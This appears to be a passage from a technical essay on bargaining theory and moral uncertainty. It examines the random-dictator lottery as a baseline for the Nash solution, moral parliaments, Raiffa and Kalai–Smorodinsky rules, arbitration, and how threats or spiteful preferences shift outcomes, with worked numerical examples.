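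In *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017) state a theorem about a group whose ideals are at 0 and 1, with at least one person at each end and losses proportional to distance. If they all bargain together and the disagreement outcome is any position x from 0 to 1, the Nash solution is x itself, because any move would make the people at one end worse off and they would refuse it. So if x is the ideal of a randomly chosen person, bargaining gives the same outcome as random dictatorship. Fain and colleagues take this as support for the view that deliberation in large groups tends to break down, and they propose a series of negotiations between random pairs instead.

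The theorem assumes that everyone already knows the disagreement outcome. In that case the group is as stuck as the people with the thermostat at 0.9, even if losses are squared. The random-dictator point instead uses the payoffs people expect before the draw. If losses are proportional to distance, the theorem still applies, because everyone values the lottery exactly as much as the certain position q. If losses are squared, everyone prefers q to the lottery, so the group is no longer deadlocked. Fain and colleagues' result is therefore an objection to bargaining from a random person's ideal after the draw, but it is an objection to the random-dictator point only if people are indifferent to the spread of outcomes.

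People with ideals between the two ends can still gain when losses are proportional to distance. Suppose three people have ideals at 0, 0.5 and 1. Under the lottery, the outer two each have an expected loss of 0.5, and the middle person has an expected loss of 1/3. Choosing 0.5 leaves the outer two's losses at 0.5 and reduces the middle person's to 0. The mean, 0.5, is the best deal that everyone will accept, but the Nash product is zero for every such deal, so maximizing it doesn't single out the mean.

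Other shapes give larger gains, or none. For two people with ideals at 0 and 1 and equal chances, each expects to lose 0.5 from the lottery, whatever the power in the loss formula:

| Loss at distance d | Expected loss from the lottery | Loss at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| d³ | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| d² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| √d | 0.5 | 0.71 |

If a person's loss is √d, where d is the distance from their ideal, even a small departure matters a lot and each further step matters less. Both people would therefore rather toss a coin between their two ideals than settle on the midpoint, and the lottery is already efficient.

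How losses grow with distance from a person's ideal may depend on the issue. In *Voter Preferences, Polarization, and Electoral Policies*, Kamada and Kojima (2014) suggest that losses that grow at an increasing rate suit economic policy, but that losses that grow at a decreasing rate may be more appropriate for moral or religious questions. If they are right, the random-dictator point leaves the least room for compromise on some of the most divisive questions.

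Conevska and Mutlu (2025), in *When Do Voters Stop Caring?*, tested the usual assumption of squared losses on anonymised ballots from the 2020 US election. Squared losses imply that people far from two candidates are very sensitive to the difference between them. For example, a supporter of Bernie Sanders should care more about the choice between Donald Trump and Jeb Bush than about that between Sanders and Hillary Clinton. They used votes on state ballot measures in California and Colorado to estimate how close each group of voters was to the two parties. In California races between two Democrats, more conservative groups abstained more often and their votes were harder to predict. The pattern reversed in races between two Republicans.

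They also looked at moderate voters in races between a Democrat and a Republican. As the candidates moved further apart, these voters first became less indifferent between them, then more indifferent. Both findings fit a utility curve shaped like a reversed S, such as a Gaussian, which is nearly flat close to the ideal, falls steeply at middle distances and flattens out again far away.

This is good evidence that distant voters stop distinguishing between candidates, but weaker evidence about bargaining. Abstention shows how much people care about a choice between two candidates, while the Nash solution depends on which gambles they would accept. The comparisons Chen and colleagues collect from users have a similar limitation, because picking one of two outputs doesn't reveal how a user would value a lottery between them.

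If the Gaussian curve did describe attitudes to risk, how much people valued the mean would depend on how far apart their ideals are. Let s be the distance from the ideal at which the curve is steepest. Two people with equal chances in the lottery prefer the midpoint if their ideals are less than about 2.2s apart, and the lottery if they are farther apart. Even then, they can do slightly better than the lottery by tossing a coin between two positions slightly closer together than their ideals, because a small move away from a person's ideal barely lowers that person's utility. At a distance of 3s, each person gains only about 0.0003 in expected utility, on a scale where the ideal is worth 1.

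## When is there anything left to bargain over?

In some cases the random-dictator lottery is already Pareto-efficient, and the Nash solution from that disagreement point is then the lottery itself. Bargaining improves on the lottery only if the parties value some option, or package of options, more than the gamble between their favourites.

Let each of two parties have utility 1 for its own favourite option and 0 for the other's. If the first party is dictator with probability p, the lottery is worth p to it and 1 − p to the second party, so their payoffs add up to 1. The lottery is inefficient, and leaves them something to bargain over, exactly when some option has payoffs that add up to more than 1. This holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1, because mixing that option with one of the favourites can make both parties better off than the lottery does. Parties with squared losses along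 a spectrum always have such an option, since they prefer the mean of their ideals to the gamble.

### Two options

If the two favourites are the only options, every possible deal is a lottery between them, and its payoffs add up to exactly 1. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt proved, the Nash solution from the worst point is then the random-dictator lottery. The reason is that a lottery with a chance λ of the first party's favourite is worth λ to that party and 1 − λ to the other, so the weighted product is

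λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p)

The slope of its logarithm is p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ), which is zero only at λ = p.

Moving the disagreement point to the random-dictator lottery changes nothing, because any other lottery would give one party a smaller chance of its favourite, and that party would refuse it.

In the slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves uses the random-dictator point as the disagreement point and applies it to eating meat. Suppose you have 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than refraining, and 10% credence that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability. Many people would say that you should refrain, because much more is at stake according to the theory that eating meat is wrong. But without a common unit, a party's utilities for two options show only which one it prefers. The strength of that preference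 can be judged only by comparison with other options.

The same limitation prevents an unlikely theory from dominating a decision just because its stakes are enormous. With two options and the lottery as the baseline, the favourite option of a theory with 1% credence is chosen 1% of the time, however high that theory's stakes are. A status quo baseline doesn't ensure this. Suppose the status quo is exactly as good as the rival theory's favourite according to the unlikely theory, but far worse than either option according to the rival. The Nash solution then always selects the unlikely theory's favourite if, for the rival, the drop from that option to the status quo is more than 99 times the difference between the two options. This follows from a formula that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive.

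Some people will not want to hold the lottery when the stakes are high. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use the lottery as the fallback for choices between indivisible options. In one of their cases, you can stop a runaway trolley from killing two strangers by pushing a man in front of it. You have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push him and 90% in one that forbids it. The theories have nothing to bargain over, so you would push him with 10% probability. One of the three philosophers finds randomising plausible in such cases, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

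They therefore offer an alternative, citing earlier work on moral parliaments. The theories bargain as if the lottery would take place, but the agent then carries out the option the lottery would be most likely to select. You would not push the man. This avoids the draw but removes the guarantee the lottery was supposed to provide, because the theory with 10% credence now gets nothing. In every choice between two options, the theory with more than half the credence would win.

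### A third option

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's third option is worth 0.7 to each theory, for a total of 1.4. With equal credences, it is worth 0.2 more to each theory than the lottery is.

Both theories can still gain from bargaining when the credences are very unequal, but much less. With a credence of 0.9 in the first theory, the lottery is worth 0.9 to that theory and 0.1 to the other. The third option alone is worse than the lottery for the first theory. A mixture of the third option and the first theory's favourite is better than the lottery for the first theory if the third option's chance is below 1/3, and for the second theory if that chance is above 1/7. The Nash solution sets the chance at about 16%, which raises the payoffs to about 0.95 and 0.11.

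A compromise doesn't have to be anyone's favourite option. In another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, 10 giraffes are stuck in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another, and both shafts are about to flood. If you block one shaft, all the animals in it will survive and those in the other will drown. If you block neither, 6 giraffes and 12 canaries will survive. You think it equally likely that a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's and that it counts a quarter as much.

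Blocking the giraffes' shaft is worth 10 to both views, and blocking the canaries' shaft is worth 20 to the first view and 5 to the second. An even lottery between the two is therefore worth 15 and 7.5. Kaczmarek and colleagues value blocking neither shaft at 16 and 8, although on their own assumptions it should be 18 and 9. Either way, blocking neither is the Nash solution, and both views prefer it to the lottery.

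### More than two parties

The two-party test extends to any number of parties. If there are finitely many options and every party has some chance of being dictator, the lottery is efficient exactly when we can give each party a positive weight so that all the parties' favourites tie for the highest weighted total of utility.

The holiday example passed this test with weights of ½, 1 and 1. For Ann, Bob and Cal's building, the library, the gym and the market tie only if the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.4 : 1. With weights of 1, 0.4 and 1, those three options each have a weighted total of 12, but the concert hall has 17.8, so the lottery is inefficient.

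With three or more parties, a compromise may benefit only some of them. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, consider three factions, each with a favourite that the other two dislike. Their Nash Lottery selects the lottery over options that maximizes the product of the voters' expected ratings, so it measures gains from a rating of zero. If there is no compromise option, each favourite's chance equals its faction's share of the voters. If two factions like a fourth option almost as much as their favourites, that option gets their combined chance, and the third faction's favourite keeps the same chance. If all three factions like the fourth option that much, it wins for certain.

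The random-dictator baseline gives a different result for the partial compromise. Say each faction has a third of the voters, and the fourth option is worth 0.9 to the first two factions and 0 to the third. If the first two put their combined two-thirds chance on the fourth option, each of them gets 0.6 instead of 0.33, but the third gains nothing, so the product of gains is zero. The Nash solution instead raises the chance of the third faction's favourite from 33% to about 43%, which leaves the other two with about 0.51 each. The third faction therefore benefits from an agreement between the other two that would not have harmed it.

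A party that is indifferent between all the options causes a worse problem. It can't gain from any deal, so the product of gains is always zero. Greaves lists this as an open problem, since the method can recommend almost nothing once we give even a little credence to an indifferent theory. We could leave the indifferent party out of the product, but a party with a very faint preference would still count in full, because multiplying its utilities by a million doesn't change which deal has the largest product.

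### What the moral-parliament developers found

How often compromises exist depends on which options the parties have and how much their values overlap. Rethink Priorities reports that bargains "happen somewhat rarely" in its Moral Parliament Tool, where each worldview gets its own share of the budget if there is no deal.

In an example from the post that introduced the tool, Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey to build a parliament resembling the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can. About two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates divided a budget among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. Moral Marketplace had the delegates for each worldview spend their share of the budget independently, while Nash Bargaining let delegates make deals first. The two methods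 behaved very similarly.

The tool's documentation explains that standard worldviews favour different beneficiaries, such as animals, people alive today or future generations. Each has projects that suit it well but that other worldviews value much less. Rethink Priorities expects compromises to be more common among closely related worldviews. Its rule of thumb is that each worldview must find a compromise project at least half as promising as its own favourite.

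This rule is stricter than necessary for two worldviews with equal budgets and no interest in each other's favourites. Suppose value is proportional to money, each worldview's favourite is worth 1 to it, and a third project is worth 0.9 to the first worldview and 0.2 to the second. If they spend 60% of the combined budget on the third project and 40% on the second worldview's favourite, they get 0.54 and 0.52, more than the 0.5 each would get by spending its own half on its favourite.

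The rule is also too strict when the favourites work against each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which it is good to create more people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. Spending all her money on a fertility programme is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, and spending it on contraception is worth the reverse. Malaria nets are worth only 3 on each. Splitting the money between fertility and contraception is worth 0 on both theories, because the effects cancel out. An even lottery is also worth 0 on both, so the nets are better on both theories. If each theory's favourite scores 1 on its own scale and the other's favourite scores 0, the nets score 0.65 on both. The worse each theory's favourite is by the other's standards, the easier it is to improve on the lottery.

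Rethink Priorities' experience doesn't apply exactly to the random-dictator point. By default, the tool assumes each project has diminishing returns, so a split budget is usually worth more to each worldview than a lottery over the whole, as it could be for James's two theories. Worldviews that started from the lottery could gain just by splitting the money. The tool's results are good evidence that different worldviews seldom want to fund a shared project, but not that a lottery over the whole budget would be hard to improve on.

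Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million varied group decisions in which voters could act strategically. On a scale from 0 for a voter's least preferred option to 100 for their favourite, average satisfaction was about 57 when a randomly drawn ballot decided the outcome and 61 under the Nash Lottery. Bargaining raised average satisfaction but still left a great deal to chance, since the most likely option under the Nash Lottery had an average probability of only about 53%. These figures depend heavily on how the simulations distributed preferences.

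### Bundling decisions

Parties with no acceptable compromise on one issue may find one if they decide several issues together. Utilitarianism and common-sense morality disagree about both of Jenny's choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and where to give the budget. If she treats the choices separately, each negotiation ends in a coin toss. The four combinations are then equally likely, and both theories get an expected payoff of

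(10 + 9 − 9 − 10) / 4 = 0

If Jenny decides both issues together, she lets two die and reduces extinction risk, and each theory's payoff is 9. The random-dictator point is still (0, 0), so bundling improves the result only by adding a package that includes each theory's preferred option on the issue where its stakes are higher.

Such a package exists whenever two parties disagree about both issues but differ about which matters more. Suppose each party's utilities for the two issues simply add up. Let a be the share of the first party's utility that depends on the first issue, and b the second party's share. If the first party wins the first issue and the second party wins the other, their payoffs are a and 1 − b, which add up to

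1 + a − b

The payoffs add up to more than 1 if a is greater than b. If b is greater, the parties can swap the issues to get a total above 1. They have nothing to trade only when a and b are equal. For Jenny, the budget accounts for 19/20 of what matters to utilitarianism and 1/20 of what matters to common-sense morality, so the payoffs add up to 1.9.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) builds such exchanges into its procedure. Each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Before voting, the delegates can trade votes on one motion for votes on another or propose new compromise options. A lottery then settles any remaining disagreement, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes.

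Theories can also trade over time. Plant, writing for the Happier Lives Institute, considers someone who has 40% credence that eating meat is seriously wrong and 60% that it is permissible, and who would prefer the meat. The theories could agree that this person will order a salad now and do more charity work later. In Greaves's treatment of meat-eating, by contrast, the dinner is the only thing to decide. Rethink Priorities notes that its tool can't model deals over time, and thinks that wagers, in which support shifts depending on how the world turns out, might be among the most common bargains. Bargains may therefore be scarce in the tool partly because of the kinds of deals it allows.

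### Does the verdict depend on how we group decisions?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard Jenny's case as a serious objection to Nash bargaining. She faces the same two choices whether she treats them separately or together, but under Nash bargaining she should toss coins in one case and choose a specific package in the other. In principle, she should consider every decision she will ever make at once, but nobody can do that. A usable method should therefore give much the same answer for many different ways of grouping her decisions, and Nash bargaining doesn't. Maximising expected moral value avoids the problem if the theories agree that the issues are separable.

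That advantage depends on having a common unit of value. Without one, we could rescale each theory so that its utilities have the same spread across the available options, and then maximise the weighted sum. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that this method also depends on how the choices are grouped. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each choice, both appear to have the same amount at stake every time, which hides the differences in stakes that make the package attractive.

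Plant responds that planning is complicated even for someone who is certain about morality. He imagines a student choosing both a career and where to donate. Dividing a career between AI safety and international development would probably mean failing at both, so the student's moral theories would do better to settle the two questions together, with the career serving one cause and most of the donations going to the other. This explains why bundling is useful, but not how much to bundle.

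Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the rule that an agent's options are the plans the agent can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat her choices as one. Hardly anyone can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the rule doesn't require that. The rule needs an account of what someone is able to decide, which they leave for other work.

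The rule also casts doubt on their own trolley case. Someone who can decide whether to push the man can presumably also leave him alone and give money to a life-saving charity afterwards. If the theory that favours pushing would give up its 10% chance in exchange for this, the lottery is inefficient, and there seemed to be no compromise only because the choice was treated in isolation.

When every separate negotiation would end in the random-dictator lottery, no party has a reason to object to bundling the issues. As long as utilities add up across issues, each party's baseline in the bundle equals its total from the separate negotiations, and no party will accept less. The choice of grouping is therefore less arbitrary than it first appears, since all the parties can agree that a larger bundle is at least as good.

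The parties may disagree about whether to combine decisions if bargaining over one of them separately already offers gains. Suppose two parties have equal chances in the lottery and equal weights in the bargaining. One decision includes option C, worth 0.9 to the first party and 0.6 to the second, and the other is only between their two favourites. Bargaining over the decisions separately gives the parties totals of about 1.31 and 1.14. Bargaining over them together gives each party 1.25, because they choose C for certain and the second party gets a 65% chance of its favourite in the other decision. Only the second party therefore prefers to combine them, so whoever sets up the bargaining has to favour one party in a case like this.

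## What if the lottery is used again to divide the remaining gains?

Measuring gains from the random-dictator point and then maximising the Nash product combines two different principles. If drawing lots is a fair way to settle the whole dispute, it seems just as fair for dividing the gains that remain once each party is sure of its lottery payoff. The parties could hold a second lottery over those gains, then a third, until there was nothing left to divide, and they would never need the Nash product.

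Soileau's procedure for two parties with equal chances works like this:

1. Calculate the random-dictator point for the deals that are still available.
2. Discard every deal that gives either party less than that.
3. Repeat with the deals that remain.

After the first round, a dictator may choose only from the remaining deals, so it can't leave the other party with less than that party had already secured in earlier rounds.

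In the earlier example, the parties' favourites are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a compromise option C is worth (0.9, 0.6). The frontier has two edges: u₂ = 1 − (4/9)u₁, between C and the second party's favourite, and u₁ = 1 − u₂/6, between C and the first party's favourite. The first lottery is worth 0.5 to each party. The most the first party can get while leaving the second with 0.5 is 1 − 0.5/6, or about 0.917. The most the second can get while leaving the first with 0.5 is 1 − (4/9) × 0.5, or about 0.778.

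| Round | First party's best remaining deal | Second party's best remaining deal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2 | (0.917, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.778) | (0.708, 0.639) |
| 3 | (0.8125, 0.639) | (0.708, 0.685) | (0.760, 0.662) |

In the third round, both parties' best deals lie on the edge between C and the second party's favourite. Their average lies on that edge too, so it is Pareto-efficient and the procedure stops.

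### Why the procedure ends at one deal

Soileau proves that the remaining deals always shrink to a single point. The sides of the smallest rectangle containing these deals are the two parties' ranges of payoffs. With an even chance of being dictator, each party gets the top of its range half the time and at least the bottom otherwise, so it expects at least the middle. Each round discards the deals that give either party less than it expects, which at least halves the rectangle's width and height. In the example, the first party's range shrinks from 1 to 0.417 and then to 0.104.

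The argument extends to more parties and unequal chances, because a party with probability p of being dictator loses at least a fraction p of its range in each round. The final point must also be efficient, since any deal better for one party and worse for none would also have survived every round.

Soileau makes three assumptions to conclude that this point is the solution. The first is that the parties value a lottery at its expected payoff. The second is that removing deals other than the selected one doesn't change the solution. The third is that if the set of deals shrinks to a point while the solution stays the same, that point is the solution.

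The second assumption is Nash's contraction independence without the condition that the disagreement point stay the same, and it is too strong without that condition. In the earlier example of dividing a prize, ruling out every division that gives the first party more than half changes the procedure's choice from (½, ½) to (¼, ¾), although (½, ½) is still available. Soileau's assumptions therefore can't all hold for every set of deals.

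Esteban and Sákovics need only the weaker assumption that the solution stays the same if we remove all the deals that some party would refuse, and no others. This doesn't cover the prize example, where we remove the divisions that the second party would refuse but keep those that the first would refuse.

Esteban and Sákovics also argue against using the Nash product to divide the remaining gains. In their example, two siblings are dividing an inheritance of €10. If they went to court, they would waste €7 and end up with €2 and €1, because one has a more influential lawyer. Once those amounts are secured, the siblings still have to divide the other €7, and they have the same lawyers. Applying the same reasoning repeatedly to what remains leads to €6.67 and €3.33, in proportion to their strength. The unweighted Nash solution instead splits the €7 equally, which gives €5.50 and €4.50. Esteban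 and Sákovics find it unappealing that, under this solution, a more destructive fight brings the siblings closer to equality.

But a weighted Nash product with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 also gives €6.67 and €3.33. The example is a good reason to match the weights to the parties' strength, but not to give up the product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt match them by using the same credences in the lottery and in the product.

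### The discrete Raiffa solution

Soileau cites only Nash's 1950 paper and seems to have rediscovered a much older rule, the discrete Raiffa solution. Trockel (2009), in *An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution*, traces it to a 1951 paper by Howard Raiffa, who published a shorter version in 1953. Raiffa discussed four rules, and later writers mixed them up. In 1984 Martin Shubik described the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as essentially Raiffa's scheme, but he illustrated it with an example that followed the discrete Raiffa procedure, and the two rules give different answers in that example.

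Raiffa started from a given disagreement point. If that point gives each of two parties its worst payoff on the frontier, either party can take its favourite outcome without pushing the other below its disagreement payoff. Raiffa's first average is then the random-dictator point, and the later steps are the same as Soileau's.

Each party has a one-half chance of being dictator, so the lottery also justifies Raiffa's one-half share, for which Esteban and Sákovics found no justification.

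Trockel compares the rule with Nash's by starting from straight frontiers. There, efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance are enough to select the middle of the stretch that both parties would accept. The two rules differ in how they extend this answer to frontiers that bend:

- **Nash** approximates the frontier from outside. In the example, with (0.5, 0.5) as the disagreement point, we extend the edge between the second party's favourite and C until the second party's payoff falls to 0.5. The line runs from (0.5, 0.778) to (1.125, 0.5), although the first party can't really get more than 0.917. Its midpoint, (0.8125, 0.639), is feasible, so it is the Nash solution.
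- **Raiffa** approximates the frontier from inside. We join the best deals that each party can really get, (0.5, 0.778) and (0.917, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.708, 0.639), which is inefficient, so we start again from there.

Trockel concludes that Raiffa's rule adds no new standard of fairness and simply applies the three standard axioms over and over.

Trockel (2014), in *Robustness of intermediate agreements for the discrete Raiffa solution*, proves that a single axiom singles out the rule if we allow problems with only one feasible deal. The axiom requires the solution to stay the same when the midpoint replaces the disagreement point and we discard the deals below it. This nearly describes the procedure itself, so it gives little independent reason to adopt the procedure. Anbarci and Sun (2013) had tried three weaker axioms, but Trockel found that stopping at the first midpoint, even when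 better deals are available, satisfies all of them. He credits the first axiomatisation to Salonen (1988).

### Comparing the rules from the same starting point

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, as de Clippel explains, is the point where the line from the disagreement point through the same midpoint meets the frontier. From (0.5, 0.5), the parties' greatest possible gains are 0.417 and 0.278. The line meets the frontier at (0.75, 0.667), where each party gets 60% of its greatest possible gain.

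| Rule, measured from (0.5, 0.5) | First party | Second party | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.81 | 0.64 | 90% |
| Discrete Raiffa | 0.76 | 0.66 | 84% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.75 | 0.67 | 83% |

The Nash solution gives the first party the highest payoff of the three because, unlike the other two, it does not reduce that party's payoff to reflect the limit of 0.917 on what it could get. For the first party, the choice of rule matters almost as much as the switch from the worst point to the random-dictator point, which lowered its Nash payoff from 0.90 to 0.81.

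The Kalai–Smorodinsky result also depends on which deals we count when measuring a party's greatest possible gain. The figures above leave out deals that the other party would refuse. A variant called the Kalai–Rosenthal solution includes them, so each party's greatest possible gain is 0.5 and the compromise is about (0.69, 0.69). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from the worst point, (0, 0), gives exactly the same compromise, so under this variant the lottery makes no difference here.

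Repeating the lottery also changes the result when people's ideals lie along a spectrum. Two of the three people sharing an office wanted the thermostat at 0 and the third wanted it at 1, and the Nash solution from the random-dictator point was the mean, 1/3. With the first lottery as the fallback, everyone would accept any position from about 0.18 to 0.58. The next dictator would choose the lower end of that range with probability two-thirds and the upper end otherwise. Repeating this process leads to about 0.315, slightly closer to the majority's ideal than 1/3.

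### Does a second lottery follow from the first?

The argument for repeating the lottery assumes that the parties will hold a second, restricted lottery if they can't agree on how to divide the remaining gains. The original fallback doesn't imply this. If talks fail and the dictator still has full control, each party's disagreement payoff remains 0.5, and the parties need some other rule to choose among the deals they all prefer to the original lottery.

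A designer could also hold two rounds of the lottery and then apply the Nash product. In the example, this gives (0.760, 0.662), the same as the discrete Raiffa solution, because the frontier is straight over the remaining stretch. So the designer has to decide how many rounds to hold, and the fairness of a single draw doesn't determine that number.

The repeated lottery is more convincing when the parties have a limited number of rounds to negotiate. Suppose a coin toss in each round picks one party to propose a deal, which the other can refuse, and a lottery over full control follows if every proposal fails. In the last round, the proposer has to offer the other party only 0.5, so before the toss the parties expect (0.708, 0.639). In the round before that, the proposer has to offer the other party what it expects from the last round, so before that toss the parties expect (0.760, 0.662).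 If the parties lose nothing by waiting, each extra round adds a step of Soileau's procedure.

Imai and Salonen (2012), in *A Characterization of a Limit Solution for Finite Horizon Bargaining Problems*, studied two parties who are chosen at random to make proposals before a deadline. As the rounds become very short, the outcome is close to the discrete Raiffa solution if the deadline is near, and approaches a Nash solution that reflects the parties' time preferences if the deadline is far away. The right rule for real negotiators therefore depends on how long they have. A designer who computes a compromise for people who never meet can't choose a rule this way, because there is no deadline.

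Nash's rule has its own kind of consistency under repetition, called disagreement point convexity. A provisional deal part of the way towards the Nash solution leaves that solution unchanged. Peters and van Damme introduced this axiom in *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* (1991). Both rules can therefore be applied in stages without changing the outcome, but they require different provisional deals.

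### Why the deal must come before the draw

Once the lottery has selected a party, that party would accept only its own favourite outcome, so the two parties must agree before either knows who will be in control.

*Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes a condition called disagreement point concavity, which requires that every party like settling now, on the basis of expected payoffs, at least as much as waiting to learn the disagreement point and bargaining then. If dictators choose efficiently, waiting is worth the random-dictator lottery's expected payoff, so any rule that leaves nobody below the random-dictator point meets this condition for that lottery.

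The Nash solution can violate the condition under other kinds of uncertainty. Suppose that failure to agree is equally likely to leave the parties at (0, 0) or at (0.5, 0.5). If they wait to find out, the Nash solution is C in the first case and (0.8125, 0.639) in the second, for an average of about (0.86, 0.62). If they settle now, using the average disagreement point of (0.25, 0.25), the solution is C. The second party then gets 0.6 instead of an average of about 0.62, so it would have preferred to wait.

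The egalitarian solution, which gives all parties equal gains, avoids this problem. The average of the two later deals is feasible and gives everyone equal gains over the average disagreement point, so the early deal can't be worse. The egalitarian solution also belongs to Chun's family of solutions, but it requires a common unit of utility.

Bossert and Peters consider more pessimistic parties, who judge an uncertain bargain by the smallest gain it might bring. They prove that a rule is efficient for such parties only if, for each set of feasible deals, it always follows the same rising path from the disagreement point to the frontier. The egalitarian solution does this, but the Nash solution doesn't.

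Settling early can be expensive for a party that fears the draw. Lippman and McCardle (2012), in *Embedded Nash Bargaining*, give an example of two litigants who dispute an asset worth $1,000,000 and can settle before legal discovery, before the trial, or not at all. The first litigant is much more risk-averse and expects an average of $405,000 from a trial, before costs. It accepts $111,907 at the start if the second litigant can make take-it-or-leave-it offers, but gets $428,955 if it makes the offers itself. Lippman and McCardle propose using the Nash solution at each stage as a middle ground, though they prove that a party's payoff still falls as it becomes more risk-averse.

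### Arbitration that imposes one side's demand

In final-offer arbitration, which is common in labour disputes, each side submits a demand and the arbiter must impose one of them. The sides can't be sure which demand the arbiter will choose, so failing to agree leads to something like a random-dictator lottery, except that each side has to name its outcome in advance.

Anbarci, Rong and Roy, in *Random-Settlement Arbitration and the Generalized Nash Solution*, analyse a version in which arbitration is uncertain. Two parties make demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. Otherwise an arbiter steps in with probability p, and then imposes the first party's demand with probability q and the second's with probability 1 − q. If no arbiter steps in, both parties get 0. Arbitration becomes less likely as the demands move further apart.

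A party that raises its demand gains if the arbiter chooses that demand, but makes a complete breakdown more likely. Anbarci and colleagues prove that the parties' demands approach the weighted Nash solution, with weights q and 1 − q, as the chance of arbitration for any fixed pair of incompatible demands approaches zero. When q is one half, this is the ordinary Nash solution. The demands remain slightly incompatible, but they become so close that arbitration almost always takes place, and the arbiter chooses between two nearly identical deals.

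The result requires p to fall slowly when demands first become incompatible and quickly when they are extreme. Anbarci and colleagues give an example in which p drops suddenly as soon as demands conflict, which makes every efficient deal an equilibrium.

This supports using the Nash product and matching its weights to the lottery's probabilities, but not using the random-dictator point as the baseline, because the theorem measures gains from the breakdown payoffs of 0. In the example with C, if we round off the frontier's corner slightly to satisfy the theorem's conditions, the parties would end up close to (0.9, 0.6), not (0.81, 0.64).

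If arbitration becomes certain, the incentive to moderate one's demands disappears. Suppose p is the same for all incompatible demands and the arbiter is equally likely to favour either side. In the example, a party that gets u from a deal could demand its favourite instead and expect p × (½ + ½u). It will keep to the deal only if

u ≥ p / (2 − p)

The highest payoff both parties can reach is about 0.69, at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from (0, 0), so no deal is stable if p is above about 82%. Anbarci and Boyd proved in 2011 that, in general, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only deal the parties can reach at the highest p that still permits agreement. When p reaches 1, both parties demand their favourites and the arbiter's choice becomes the random-dictator lottery. An experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich confirmed that agreement breaks down in this way when p is very high.

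A guaranteed lottery is therefore a poor way to make real negotiators compromise if they must submit their demands simultaneously. This matters less to a designer who uses the lottery only to compute a baseline and then selects the compromise directly.

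## Can a party gain from extreme or false preferences?

When the random-dictator point is the baseline, a party can't gain by threatening to hurt the others, because the calculation assumes that a dictator carries out its own favourite option and never punishes anyone. A party can still gain if it sincerely wants something the others hate, or if it lies about what it wants.

### Threats

In the earlier example, the parties' favourites are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a compromise option, C, is worth (0.9, 0.6). The Nash solution from the random-dictator point of (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.81, 0.64). Suppose the second party also had a spiteful option, worth −1 to the first party and only 0.5 to itself. If the second party could make this option the disagreement point, the Nash solution would be about (0.06, 0.97). But as dictator it would choose its favourite, so the spiteful option does not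 change the random-dictator point.

Some other baselines do reward threats. Diffractor's forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* discusses the cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value, a solution for parties who can pay each other. Each party picks the fallback strategy that maximises its own payoff minus the other's, and the two then split the gains from agreement equally. Suppose one party acquires a weapon that it is indifferent to using and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. If they disagree, the victim loses $1,000 and the owner loses nothing. Agreement saves $1,000, which they split equally, so the victim pays the owner $500. Both parties therefore have a reason to invent more harmful weapons, even if they never use them.

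Diffractor objects that the owner would choose this fallback only because it expects the victim to give in. If talks failed, the owner would wish it had committed to something else. Diffractor tentatively suggests a fallback in which each party's strategy is its best response to the other's, but there are usually many such fallbacks, and it is unclear how to extend the idea beyond two parties.

The random-dictator lottery also uses only actions that a party would want to carry out, and it gives a definite disagreement point for any number of parties, unless a party's top choices are tied. For example, an owner who is indifferent between using the weapon and not using it might use it if chosen as dictator. Random priority prevents this by letting the victim break the tie.

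A comment under the post points out that a fallback based on best responses gives agents an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining. The lottery has the same weakness, because a party that gains nothing by threatening an action it doesn't want to take may still gain by changing its preferences so that it wants to take it.

### Favourites that others hate

Suppose a new option, H, consists of the second party's old favourite plus a public humiliation of the first party, which the second party mildly enjoys. H is worth −1 to the first party and 1.01 to the second. The second party would now choose H as dictator, so the random-dictator point becomes

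- First party: ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0
- Second party: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1.01 = 0.505

The frontier between C and the second party's old favourite is still u₂ = 1 − (4/9)u₁. By the slope rule,

(1 − (4/9)u₁ − 0.505) / (u₁ − 0) = 4/9

This simplifies to 0.495 = (8/9)u₁, so u₁ ≈ 0.56 and u₂ ≈ 0.75. The compromise is now a 62% chance of C and a 38% chance of the second party's old favourite, compared with 90% and 10% before. H has no chance of being chosen, but its availability lowers the first party's utility by about 0.26 and raises the second party's by about 0.11.

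The second party hardly cares whether it gets H or its old favourite. The size of the shift depends mainly on how much the first party hates H. If H were worth −3.3 to the first party, the Nash solution would be the second party's old favourite for certain, and the first party would get 0.

The lottery still guarantees the first party at least half of the distance from its worst feasible outcome to its best, but this protects the party much less now that H has lowered its worst outcome from 0 to −1.

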